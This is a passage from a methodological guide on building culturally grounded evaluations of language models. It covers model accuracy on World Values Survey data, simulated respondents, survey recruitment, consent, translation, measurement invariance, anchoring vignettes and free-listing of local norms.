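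The models did much worse on how countries had changed since about 1999. Their descriptions of a country best matched, on average, a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of the 24 model-country pairs. Telling a model which year to describe barely helped.

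Models may have learned some of the World Values Survey's public results in training, so their accuracy on surveyed countries may not carry over to places without a survey. The models' errors were also hard to predict. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were in East and South-East Asia. Most of those countries have plenty of text online, so a builder cannot judge how well a model represents a society just from the amount of text about it.

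### Borrowing a neighbour's data

A builder without reference data might reasonably use answers from the most similar country that has some. Rystrøm and colleagues compared value polarity scores across the countries in their study and found that most correlations were between 0.7 and 0.95. Countries largely agree on which values are popular, even across continents.

Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that answers from people in another country can be a better substitute for missing survey data than a model's answers. They prompted models to answer as people from 15 countries and measured how far the models' answers were from real ones. With a standard persona prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from the real answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With a prompt that software had tuned on real answers, they were about twice as far.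 Part of this gap probably arises because a model's single answers tend to be more extreme than a country's averages. Still, someone building an evaluation in Ghana might do better with Nigerians' answers than with a model's guess at Ghanaians' answers.

High correlations can mislead, though. When two countries' answers correlate at 0.9, about a fifth of the variation in one country's answers is still unexplained by the other's. Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If 90%, 70% and 50% of people in one country approve of three things, and 50%, 30% and 10% approve of them in another, the correlation is perfect even though the countries are 40 points apart on each.

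It is also unclear what makes two countries culturally similar. Kabir and colleagues describe the Philippines as culturally close to Bangladesh because they are near each other on the World Values Survey map. But most Filipinos are Catholic and most Bangladeshis are Muslim, and the map doesn't show whether they greet a grandmother or refuse a second helping in the same way. Geographic closeness is also an unreliable guide. In Daryani and colleagues' data, Japan and South Korea reversed direction while Taiwan kept moving the same way, so a neighbour that was a good match in 2005 may be a poor one now.

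### Predicting from cultural dimensions

Another approach is to infer a community's norms from a few general traits. Hofstede's six dimensions, for example, include individualism and "power distance" (how far people accept unequal power). If a community scores high on power distance, a builder might predict that employees there should not contradict a manager in public. At best, a few scores can produce predictions about hundreds of situations, and some of those predictions will be right.

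Khan and colleagues tested a modest version of the idea. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the results were close to chance, both for people's answers and for models'. With most of the dimensions included, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but this is partly because the groups were defined by the same six scores. A builder who knows only that a community is collectivist can therefore infer little about its other dimensions, and even less about specific customs such as table manners. Such predictions are known to fail for Latin American societies, which value collectivism but encourage people to see themselves as independent.

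Hofstede's scores come from a 24-question survey, so a community that nobody has surveyed has no scores. A builder could use the national average or a neighbour's scores instead, but the errors from borrowing data would add to the errors in the prediction.

Even accurate scores would leave the hardest step undone, which is working out what behavior a value leads people to expect in a particular situation. A community that respects elders could expect a guest to accept an older woman's stew at once, because refusing would insult her, or to refuse twice first, because accepting at once would seem greedy.

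### Simulating respondents

The newest substitute is to have a language model simulate the respondents. A researcher describes a person by age, sex, education and where they live, asks the model to answer as that person, and repeats this a thousand times. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the optimism about this method to Argyle and colleagues, who used such prompts to reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys.

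The most promising result for missing cultures comes from Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained models further on country-level results from two global surveys to make their predicted answers match real ones. The trained models predicted much better than other methods, even for countries and questions left out of the training. A builder could in principle train a model the same way and then use it to predict answers from Ghana. But Cao and colleagues report that even their best models struggled with the task.

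Other researchers have found that simulated people differ too little between countries. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models details about 64,000 real people in 64 countries and had them predict each person's satisfaction with life. The models' average error was 1.57 to 1.80 points, against 1.37 for a simple statistical formula fitted to other people's survey answers. After the researchers accounted for income, health and other personal details, the satisfaction people reported ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country. The models' predictions put nearly all countries within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, even though the prompts stated each person's country.

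Errors also tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Many of these countries are also missing from published research, so simulation is likely to be least accurate where a builder needs it most. The models in this study were small or are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Models can also misrepresent differences within a country. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reviews a test on American and international surveys in which models overstated how well identity predicts attitudes. Simulated old villagers may then all hold the views that outsiders expect of them. In another test, with a survey from Chile, how closely simulated answers matched real ones varied widely from question to question.

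Average answers can look right even when the underlying data are wrong. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated respondents with Lithuanian workplace surveys and found that the averages were plausible, but the answers to related questions did not fit together as real people's did. The study also raises measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Translators already struggle to meet this condition with human respondents. When a model that learned mostly from English both translates the question and answers it, the problem can arise in both steps.

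Even researchers who work on simulation are cautious about it. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) warns against treating simulated answers as faithful representations of real societies. Zewail goes further in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, saying that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

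### Checking a substitute

A builder can test any of these methods on a country that has data. For example, they could hide Kenya's survey answers, predict them from Nigeria's or with a model, and compare the predictions with the real answers. Repeating this for many countries gives a typical error.

That figure does not measure the error for the missing community. Even among surveyed countries, the models' errors in Daryani and colleagues' study were more than four times as large for Thailand as for Iran. Errors are likely to be larger for communities without data, because these tend to be poorer, smaller or less visible online. The rehearsal can also only use questions that surveys have asked, which are mostly about politics, religion and trust. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must validate simulated answers separately for each procedure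 and use. A good result on Kenyans' trust in government, for example, would not justify using the method for questions about Ghanaian condolences.

Simulated data have a further flaw when they are used to evaluate the model that produced them, because the test compares the model with itself. Suppose a model simulates 200 adults from the invented community, and only 30 of them expect a guest to refuse the first offer of food. If the builder uses these answers as the standard, the same model gets full marks for advising a user to accept the stew at once. A different model might make the same mistake if it learned from similar text.

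A small survey of real people would reveal the error. In that community, 172 of 200 adults (86%) expect the first refusal, so a random sample of 50 would probably include about 43 of them, far more than the 7 or 8 that the simulation implies. Local evidence can also improve a simulation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that giving a model research findings from underrepresented places substantially improved its predictions, although a gap remained.

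A builder needs far fewer answers to show that a substitute is badly wrong than to show that it is accurate enough to grade a model. Showing that it is accurate enough would take roughly as many local respondents as a direct survey, and the builder could then use their answers as the standard instead. Checking the substitute on only a few questions and trusting it on the others would save some work, but this assumes that a good match on one subject predicts a good match on another. Khan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that.

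## Choosing the community, recruiting people and wording the questions

Before collecting new answers, a builder has to decide whose answers count. For a test about hospitality among the Akan, "Ghanaians" is too broad, and "the Akan" may be too. The Akan include the Asante and the Fante, city dwellers and villagers, and Christians and Muslims. Their expectations of a guest could differ by subgroup, place or religion.

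### Defining the community

Test designers usually use a country or a language as a proxy for a culture, according to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers. Country labels are convenient because governments and survey organisations publish figures by country, but a national average can hide a minority's custom. If 10% of a country's people expect a guest to refuse food twice and everyone else expects the guest to accept at once, a model that followed the majority custom would give bad advice to anyone visiting a minority household.

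A builder can define the community more precisely by combining several attributes:

- **Language** is fairly easy to check and also settles which language the survey needs. But it leaves out members who grew up speaking something else, and it can join peoples who share little besides the language.
- **Region** suits customs that neighbours share whatever their ancestry, though it also takes in recent arrivals.
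- **Ethnicity** depends on how people describe themselves. Interviewers should ask about it, and allow more than one answer, because surnames and appearance are poor guides.
- **Religion** matters most for subjects such as food, mourning and contact between men and women. Members of one faith can still differ widely in how strictly they observe it.
- **Age** and **town or country** usually work better as divisions inside the community, since customs often change between generations and when people move to cities.

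For the invented community where guests refuse food twice, the definition might be "adults who grew up in the highland districts, speak the local language at home and still live in the country". This excludes emigrants, who may also use the model but whose customs may have changed. The builder can accept that as long as the exclusion is stated in the published test.

In *Navigating cross-cultural research*, Broesch, Crittenden and colleagues (2020) say that researchers need a reason for studying a particular population. They warn against choosing a group because it is well known among researchers, or just because it is "non-Western". For an evaluation, a good reason might be that many people in the community already ask a chatbot for advice and nobody knows how well it serves them.

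Splitting the community too finely leaves too few people in each group. Six attributes with two categories each produce 64 combinations, so a survey of 200 people would have about three in each. Interviews with a few members can show which one or two divisions matter for the customs being tested.

### How much a country label explains

The best evidence on this question comes from Europe. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, August 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 people who answered the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked each model the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times and took the most common answer to each. They scored how close each respondent's answers were to the model's, and tested how well country and 15 personal characteristics predicted the scores.

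Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation between people, depending on the model. All 15 characteristics together, including education, income, religion and age, explained about as much or less. Country and characteristics combined explained 27.8% to 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model.

Differences in wealth and schooling also explained little of the gaps between countries, which hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people. The largest gap, between Sweden and Bulgaria, was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the whole sample, Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people living comfortably scored about 0.04 higher than those struggling most on their income.

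The result depended heavily on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which also covered subjects such as gay rights and climate change. Neither set covered manners, so the study cannot show how closely rules about food or greetings follow national borders.

The percentages also describe people's distance from a model, not from each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 get the same score despite disagreeing completely. The 15 characteristics did not include language or region within a country, which may be the main divisions in a place like Ghana. The study supports recording both country and personal background, but not treating a country as a single culture.

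Letting the characteristics interact in complicated ways barely improved the predictions. If that also held in the builder's community, a small survey could estimate the differences between old and young and between town and village separately, without recruiting people from every combination of age and location.

### Finding people without an online panel

Survey companies in rich countries keep panels of people who have agreed to answer questions online. Many communities have no such panel, or have one that reaches only young people in the capital. The main alternatives suit different purposes, and the numbers below are rough guides to what a small team can manage.

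| Way of reaching people | Likely bias | Workable number | What the answers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household sample | Misses migrant workers, people who are rarely at home and remote places | 200 to 1,000 or more | Percentages for the whole community, with a margin of error |
| Referral chain | Favours people with many contacts and misses isolated circles | 100 to 500 | Approximate percentages, after correction |
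| Local university | Favours young, educated and urban people | 50 to 300 | Trials of the questions, or a standard for students only |
| Community organisations | Favour active members and people whom leaders consider respectable | 30 to 200 | Discovery of norms, and approximate percentages if several different organisations agree |

For a household sample, the team picks areas at random, giving larger areas a higher chance, then picks homes within each area and one adult within each home. Interviewers can read the questions aloud, so people who can't read can take part. The method becomes expensive when a community is thinly spread. If its members make up 2% of the population, interviewers would have to approach about 10,000 randomly chosen adults to find 200 members.

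With a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error for a percentage near 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or roughly 10 percentage points for 100 people, 7 for 200 and 5 for 400. Household samples are usually less precise because neighbours tend to resemble each other. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of people by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number interviewed in each place and ρ is how alike people in the same place are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, interviewing 10 people in each of 20 villages gives a design effect of 1.9, so the 200 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 105 people. Interviewing 5 people in each of 40 villages raises that to about 143. Customs can vary sharply from village to village, so it is usually better to visit more places than to interview more people in each.

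A referral chain starts with a few members of the community, who each invite two or three others, and those people invite more. It can reach people who aren't on any list, such as members of a minority scattered through a large city. Someone who knows 40 other members is about four times as likely to be invited as someone who knows 10, so analysts give the better-connected person's answers a quarter of the weight. This correction works only if people estimate their contacts accurately and the chains run long enough to get beyond the starting members' own circles. Even then, a referral sample may be only as precise as a random sample half its size or less.

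Universities are the easiest place to recruit, but the people recruited there can differ greatly from the wider population. Weiss and Roberts (2018) recruited through educational institutions in Rwanda and the Philippines for *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*. Women made up 84% of the 423 Rwandans. The average age was almost 22 in Rwanda and 15.5 in the Philippines, so a difference between the samples could reflect age as easily as culture.

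Churches, mosques, farmers' cooperatives and market associations can reach older people and those with little schooling. Their leaders' support also helps when people distrust strangers. But a leader may send the members who know the customs best, and they may describe how the elders think guests should behave. Broesch and colleagues also warn that the first people to approach a foreign researcher may differ from their neighbours, and that those left out may suffer for it.

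A builder who cannot afford a household sample could recruit 200 people through several different kinds of organisation, with quotas for gender, age, and town or village residence. The builder could also record how each person was recruited and compare answers across the organisations. If churchgoers and market traders give similar answers, the choice of organisation probably matters little. If they disagree, interviewing more people through the same organisations won't show which answer is typical, because the larger sample would have the same bias.

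### Consent, pay and control of the data

Standard consent forms come from medical research and can mislead people elsewhere. Where people sign papers only for courts, officials or hospitals, they may think a signature has consequences the researcher never intended. Broesch and colleagues suggest discussing the project with the community first, then asking each person individually for consent. They also treat consent as ongoing, so people can ask new questions or change their minds as the work proceeds.

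When researchers explain an AI evaluation to participants, they need to say that the answers will help to judge a chatbot, whether a company will see the answers, and whether anyone may use them to train a model. They also need to say when it becomes too late to withdraw, since nobody can recall a dataset after others have copied it.

The right rate of pay varies by project, but a sensible starting point is the local wage for similar work, plus travel and lost earnings. Very low pay exploits people, and very high pay can make a poor person feel unable to refuse. Weiss and Roberts paid nothing because students took part during class time, which can also make it hard to refuse. Translators and people who help write the questions should earn more than respondents because their work is skilled.

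People may expect more than money in return for taking part. For *Ethical Challenges of Cross-Cultural Research*, Wefers, Krüger and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about a psychology project in the Ecuadorian Andes. They included Kichwa mothers who had taken part and local research assistants. The interviews suggested that relationships between equals and a balance between giving and receiving were important. Ten interviews are too few to establish what most Kichwa people want, but they show that a builder can ask participants about research ethics before settling the rules.

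Many researchers have seen projects fall short of this. Raval, Baiden and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Researchers Engaging in Majority World Research*, surveyed 232 researchers who work with communities in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. One respondent complained that European and American partners were "interested in the data from Africa but not to promote scholarly collaboration". *Global minds and local contexts* (2026) argues that local scholars should have the final say on whether a study's questions and methods make sense in their culture. In practice, local co-authors would join before anyone wrote the questions and could reject any that made no sense.

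The community may also want control over the data. Broesch and colleagues describe recommended practices for research with Indigenous communities in Canada, under which participating communities keep ownership of the data. Such an agreement can state who may use the answers, for what purpose, and who decides on new requests. It may conflict with funders' demands for open data. One compromise is to publish percentages and keep individual answers private, particularly in a small village where someone's age, sex and occupation could identify them.

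Returning the results takes time and money, so the budget needs to cover it. Some of Broesch's co-authors gave participants memory cards with project photographs and recordings to open on their phones. A visit before publication also lets people correct misreadings. For example, a builder might learn that the guests who accepted the first offer in the survey were thinking of tea, which nobody in the community refuses.

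### The same words can measure different things

To test whether young children recognise themselves, researchers often secretly mark a child's forehead and place the child in front of a mirror. In Western samples, children usually reach for the mark by 18 months. Broesch and colleagues describe a study elsewhere in which only 2 of 82 children aged one to six removed it. The researchers who ran it concluded that the others probably did recognise themselves but left the mark alone because an adult in authority had put it there, so the test had measured obedience rather than self-recognition.

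Survey questions can fail in the same way. In rural Poland, researchers planned to ask women about "modern" and "traditional" contraception. In interviews beforehand, women reported very different use when asked about "natural" and "artificial" contraception instead, and the planned wording apparently led to underreporting. Both versions were correct Polish, so checking the translation alone would not have revealed the problem.

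#### Back-translation and team translation

Researchers usually check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One person translates the questions into the new language, another translates them back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches some errors, and researchers who cannot read the new language can still take part. But a bad translation can also pass this check. Walde and Völlm (2023), in *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation*, give the example of a European survey that asked about "care services", including child care. The German translation used *Pflegedienste*, which was translated back as "care services" and so matched the original. In German, however, the word refers to care for people who are ill or old, so it did not fit child care.

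Back-translation also favors stiff, literal wording, because it is easiest to turn back into the original. A natural local phrase may look like a mistake when translated back.

Team translation tries to find these problems through discussion. The best-known version is TRAPD, short for its five steps:

1. **Translation:** at least two people translate the questions independently and note their doubts.
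2. **Review:** the translators meet experts on questionnaires and on the subject, compare versions and agree on one.
3. **Adjudication:** someone who did not translate settles the remaining disagreements and decides whether the text is ready.
4. **Pretest:** the team tries the questions on people like the intended respondents.
5. **Documentation:** the team records its choices and reasons so that others can check them.

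Walde and Völlm used this method to translate a British questionnaire for patients in secure psychiatric hospitals into German. They struggled to find suitable translators and settled on four German speakers who had lived in Britain, none of them a professional translator. Two were psychiatrists, one had studied psychology, and the fourth had trained in pharmacy and served as the layperson, whose wording patients might find easier to follow. Someone building an evaluation in a small language will probably face the same shortage and can recruit a similar mix of people, such as a teacher, a nurse and a market trader.

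*Development of a method and an assessment construct for person-centered translation* calls TRAPD the gold standard but notes that researchers have not agreed on how to judge a translation's quality. The main reason to prefer TRAPD is therefore that a discussion between knowledgeable people should catch errors like the German one.

A test for one community can need much less of this work if local people write the questions in their own language. Only the published explanation then needs to be in English. Translation still matters if members speak two languages, and some words, particularly those for emotions, have no close equivalent.

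#### Asking what people understood

In a cognitive interview, a respondent answers a draft question and then explains what they took it to mean. The interviewer may ask the respondent to think aloud or follow up with questions such as "What does 'guest' mean here?" or "Who were you imagining?"

In the invented community, a draft question might be "Should a guest refuse the first offer of food?" An older woman answers no, because refusing food is an insult. When asked what the guest should do instead, she explains that the guest should say "I have just eaten" and wait for the host to offer again. Her explanation matches the custom exactly, but she does not call it refusing, so her "no" would have counted as evidence against the custom. A better question describes the scene and asks what the guest should say.

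Walde and Völlm interviewed 17 patients in two rounds, nine in the first and eight in the second. They chose patients by age, sex, diagnosis, intellectual ability and other characteristics so that small groups, such as women, were not left out by chance. The first round already showed that changes were needed. This sample is far too small to estimate how common a misunderstanding is, but even one person's explanation can expose a faulty question.

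### Measurement invariance

To compare groups, researchers also need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work in the same way in each group. The usual test treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

The trait is what the researchers want to measure, such as respect for elders, with zero set at an average level. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises as the trait rises. The intercept, τ, is the answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait. Researchers fit the equation to several questions at once and check for three levels of invariance:

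- **Configural invariance** means that the same questions belong together in each group. It fails if giving an older person a seat reflects respect for elders in one place and courtesy towards women in another.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether respect rises with age by the same amount in both groups.
- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are equal as well, which researchers need before they compare averages.

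A survey might ask people to rate the statement "I always give up my bus seat to an older person" from 1 to 5. Villagers who rarely take a bus might choose 3 while townspeople choose 4, even if they respect elders equally. The two groups' intercepts then differ by one point, and anyone comparing their averages would wrongly conclude that the villagers are less respectful.

Large surveys often fail these tests. *A Meeting Report*, on a 2018 conference hosted by the OECD, notes that formal tests very often reject invariance between countries. Wightman and colleagues cite research finding that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside rich democracies. This makes the survey-matching scores that many researchers have published for poorer countries less trustworthy. The European Social Survey's value questions do better, with evidence of metric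 invariance, but that alone does not justify comparing countries' averages.

The tests need several questions on the same concept and usually a few hundred people in each group. A builder who has only one question about the third offer of food cannot run them and has to rely on interviews and careful wording instead.

### Response styles and the reference-group effect

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence), some prefer the ends of the scale (extreme responding) and some stay near the middle. Weiss and Roberts cite a study of 21 countries in which extreme answers were most common in several African and South-East Asian countries and least common in Germany. Two groups with the same opinions can therefore have different average scores.

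Pairs of opposite statements can reveal acquiescence. If 80% of respondents agree that a guest should accept the first offer and 45% agree that a guest should decline it, at least 25% must have agreed with both. Asking people to choose between the two actions avoids the problem.

The reference-group effect is harder to see. People asked whether they are tall, polite or independent usually compare themselves with those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues illustrate this with height in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* A man of 175 cm may feel tall where the average is 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm may feel short where it is 183 cm, so the shorter man would rate himself as taller.

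They suspected that this explained why published studies did not consistently find East Asians more collectivistic than North Americans, as psychologists widely believed them to be. Only 42 of 76 published comparisons showed that difference, about what chance would produce, but fourteen Japan specialists saw it on all 23 statements in a common questionnaire.

Heine and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person answered it three times, once as usual, once in comparison with most Japanese and once in comparison with most North Americans. Changing the comparison group enlarged the expected differences. The result fits their explanation, but participants may also have relied on stereotypes when they compared themselves with foreigners, and the specialists may have relied on them too.

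*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* reports that countries' average self-ratings of conscientiousness did not correlate with behavioural and demographic signs of it, but people's views of their national character did.

A newer paper, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, disputes the effect using two international surveys in which people rated their own social and economic position. If people compared themselves only with others from their own country, their ratings would not rise with national wealth, but they rose strongly. This rules out an effect strong enough to erase every difference. A weaker effect could still shrink differences, and Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison. People also see foreign wealth on television and online, but few know how often a host in another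 country offers stew.

### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a way to correct such ratings. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people, who are described the same way to everyone. Differences in how groups rate the imaginary people show how the groups use the scale.

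Suppose the builder asks people in the capital and in mountain villages, "How insistent are you when you offer food to a guest?" The scale runs from 1, "not at all", to 5, "extremely". Respondents also rate three hosts. In this example, everyone in the same place gives the same answers, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Person rated | Capital | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who offers once | 2 | 1 |
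| Ben, who offers three times | 4 | 2 |
| Cara, who offers five times | 5 | 4 |
| The respondent | 3 | 3 |

The average self-rating is 3 in both places, so hosts look equally insistent in the raw answers. But people in the capital rate themselves between Ana and Ben, which means they offer about twice, while villagers rate themselves between Ben and Cara, which means they offer about four times.

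To turn this into a score, the builder gives 1 to anyone below Ana, 2 to anyone level with her, 3 to anyone between Ana and Ben, and so on up to 7 for anyone above Cara. The capital scores 3 and the villages score 5. In a real survey, the builder would score each respondent before averaging, and would need a rule for people who rated the hosts in the wrong order.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves and for the imaginary hosts. It fails if they judge themselves more kindly. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the descriptions the same way, which would not hold if villagers assume that Ana's guest is her sister, who needs only one offer.

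Both assumptions can fail. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them with people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, and found that neither held between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa, but not within others. Weiss and Roberts's study shows that more reliable scores are not necessarily better predictors. The correction made the personality scores more reliable, but their correlations with life satisfaction barely changed and those with bad behaviour at work weakened.

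Vignettes also make a survey longer. For this reason, Hu, Lee and colleagues tried pictures in place of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022). Pictures might also help respondents who cannot read. For many customs, a simpler solution is to ask "How many times would you offer?" and avoid the word "insistent".

### When to drop comparison across cultures

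An evaluation that tests only whether a model suits one community needs only that community's standard. The builder can leave out foreign samples, internationally standard wording and tests of invariance between countries. Survey questions can then use local names for customs and cover situations that exist nowhere else.

Even within one community, the questions have to mean the same thing to everyone if the standard combines answers in two languages, or from town and village. Response styles matter too, because a general habit of agreeing can make a weak norm look strong even without a comparison to another country.

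A builder who wants to say that a model serves one community worse than another still needs to compare across cultures. Scores of 60% and 80% on two locally written tests do not prove this, because one test may have harder questions. Including a small set of the same situations in both tests would help, if people in both places understand them the same way. APS Observer's *Psychological Science Needs the Entire Globe, Part 2* (2021) describes a slower alternative, in which researchers study each culture independently and on its own terms before looking for common findings.

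Journal reviewers may ask for a Western sample anyway. About 14% of the researchers Raval and colleagues surveyed reported such requests. A Western sample can't show whether a reply would suit a guest in the highlands, but a few dozen outsiders' answers can help identify questions that a model could answer correctly using only Western assumptions.

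## Surveying local norms

Survey questions written for other cultures can miss the norms that matter most locally. It is safer to start with open questions to learn which situations people in the community care about, and then write closed questions about those situations.

### What borrowed questions cost

BLEnD, a benchmark about daily life in 16 regions, includes the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" and another about how people there celebrate Halloween. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet et al., 2026) points out that the communities in Northern Nigeria celebrate neither holiday. The paper also counts BLEnD among the benchmarks that let local people write their own questions, so local involvement alone does not keep out questions about foreign customs.

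A survey question about a custom that a culture doesn't have can add a false answer to the evaluation. If the survey asks what Nigerians eat at Thanksgiving, a respondent who wants to be helpful may name some festive dish, which the evaluation then treats as correct. A model that invents a Nigerian Thanksgiving dinner could match that answer, while a model that says people there don't celebrate Thanksgiving would lose the point.

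Uzor and colleagues built a benchmark from Igbo community sources. Its 296 questions cover family, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and social customs. One is about what a family understands when a kola nut breaks into five parts, a question few outsiders would think to ask. Native speakers checked every question, and the team changed or removed those they could not agree on. This catches mistakes, but it can also remove real customs that community members dispute. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording such disputes and letting the community say which matter.

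The survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), has a milder form of the problem. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues took all ten situations and twelve of the fifteen behaviours from an earlier study of 33 nations. They asked local collaborators to report anything irrelevant to their society and invited suggestions on the whole survey. This process can remove a bad question but is less likely to add a custom that nobody on the central team has heard of. The situations include a library, a cinema, a job interview and a city pavement, but not a visit to someone's home.

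### Interviews and free listing

A survey of local norms can start with a few long conversations. An interviewer might ask people to describe the last meal they had at someone else's house, who was there, and whether anyone felt embarrassed. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest consulting community members at this stage about which roles, harms and disputed norms the test should cover.

The next step is free listing, in which people name everything that comes to mind on a subject. For the invented community where guests refuse food twice, the prompt could be "Tell me all the ways a guest can give offence at a meal." The method suits questions about wrongdoing. In *Gods are watching and so what?*, researchers asked people in 15 cultures to list what angers a local god.

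*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (Keddem, Barg and Frasso, 2021) recommends starting with a practice question, such as naming animals, because people rarely answer in lists. The interviewer writes down each answer word for word. A short interview can take five minutes. As a rule of thumb, new interviews add little after about 20 people from a fairly uniform group, so a builder who expects town and village to differ needs about 20 from each. This guidance draws on 16 health studies by researchers in Philadelphia, and the number may be too low elsewhere. If the last five people interviewed still mention new offences, the builder should continue.

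In *Local perceptions of mental health in Iran, Semnan Province*, interviewers kept prompting people until they could think of no more items, then asked them to explain each one in a sentence or two. The explanations matter because an item like "being cold" could mean failing to greet the grandmother or refusing a third helping of food.

People may also be wary of admitting their own lapses. *A mixed methods approach for measuring topic sensitivity in conservation* describes group listing sessions about the rules of protected areas, in which the researchers stressed that they wanted to know about the rules, not about who broke them. They met men and women separately, and in Tanzania they also separated herders from farmers. Groups help people speak freely, but members hear one another's answers, so individual interviews are better for counting how many people think of a particular item.

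#### Scoring the lists

Before counting, the team has to combine different wordings of the same idea. Keddem and colleagues do this in rounds, combining forms of the same word first, then synonyms, then related ideas, with help from community members where possible. The last round needs the most care because it can merge separate offences. For example, "taking food too soon" might cover both accepting the first offer and starting before the eldest person.

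A common score for each item is Smith's S, which rises when more people mention the item and when they mention it earlier:

S = (1/N) × Σ (L − R + 1)/L

N is the number of people, L is the length of a person's list, and R is the item's position in it. Anyone who leaves the item out adds zero. Suppose three people give these lists:

- Person A: taking the first offer, starting before the eldest, leaving food, refusing a third time
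- Person B: starting before the eldest, taking the first offer
- Person C: eating with the left hand, complaining about the salt, starting before the eldest, talking about money

| Offence | Person A | Person B | Person C | Smith's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting before the eldest | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Taking the first offer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Eating with the left hand | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
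| Refusing a third time | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Researchers usually plot the scores from highest to lowest and keep the items before the curve flattens. A builder should also keep a few low-scoring items for the next stage, because people list what comes to mind and may not think of a rule that almost nobody breaks. In the invented community, 181 of 200 adults would find a third refusal cold, yet that item has the lowest score here.

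The wording of the prompt also changes the list. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (Ng and Cauchi, 2026) analysed lists from 399 adults in the Pacific nation, who named their favourite foods, their traditional foods and the three foods they ate most often. Rice scored highest among the foods people ate most often, but breadfruit came first among traditional foods, and rice was not among the leading ones. A prompt about "traditional manners" could likewise produce customs that people remember but no longer follow. The interviewers deliberately left "traditional" undefined, and rural respondents included rice among their traditional foods.

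A newer risk with lists and other open answers collected online is that respondents may get them from a chatbot. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people on the online panel Prolific to write the morals of stories without using AI, but still replaced about 12% of the answers for being too similar to ones that models had written. If such answers stay in the reference data, the test partly compares models with models. Removing them can also discard genuine answers, since some people think of the same moral as a model. Face-to-face interviews largely avoid this problem.

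### Turning a list into vignettes

"Taking the first offer" is too vague to test, because it leaves out who made the offer, where, and who is exempt. Vignettes, or short described scenes, supply these details. The builder writes a basic scene and changes one part of it at a time:

- **Relationship:** the person offering food is a friend's mother, the guest's own sister, an employer or a stranger.
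- **Setting:** the meal is an ordinary supper, a wedding or a funeral.
- **Act:** the guest accepts at once, accepts the third offer or refuses all three.

One version might read, "Dan is hungry. At supper, his friend's mother offers him stew for the first time, and he takes it at once." Respondents then rate what Dan did from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate), the scale Eriksson and colleagues used.

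Four relationships, three settings and three acts make 36 scenes, too many for one sitting. If 200 people each rate nine, every scene can get 50 ratings. Eriksson and colleagues also gave each person only some of the scenes, chosen at random. Scenes averaged about 54 ratings in each society, but some got only one. A builder can avoid such gaps by assigning scenes evenly in advance.

The ratings show which details the test should vary. If accepting at once averages 2.1 with a friend's mother and 5.6 with a sister, the test has to cover both relationships. If suppers and weddings get the same ratings, the test needs only one of them.

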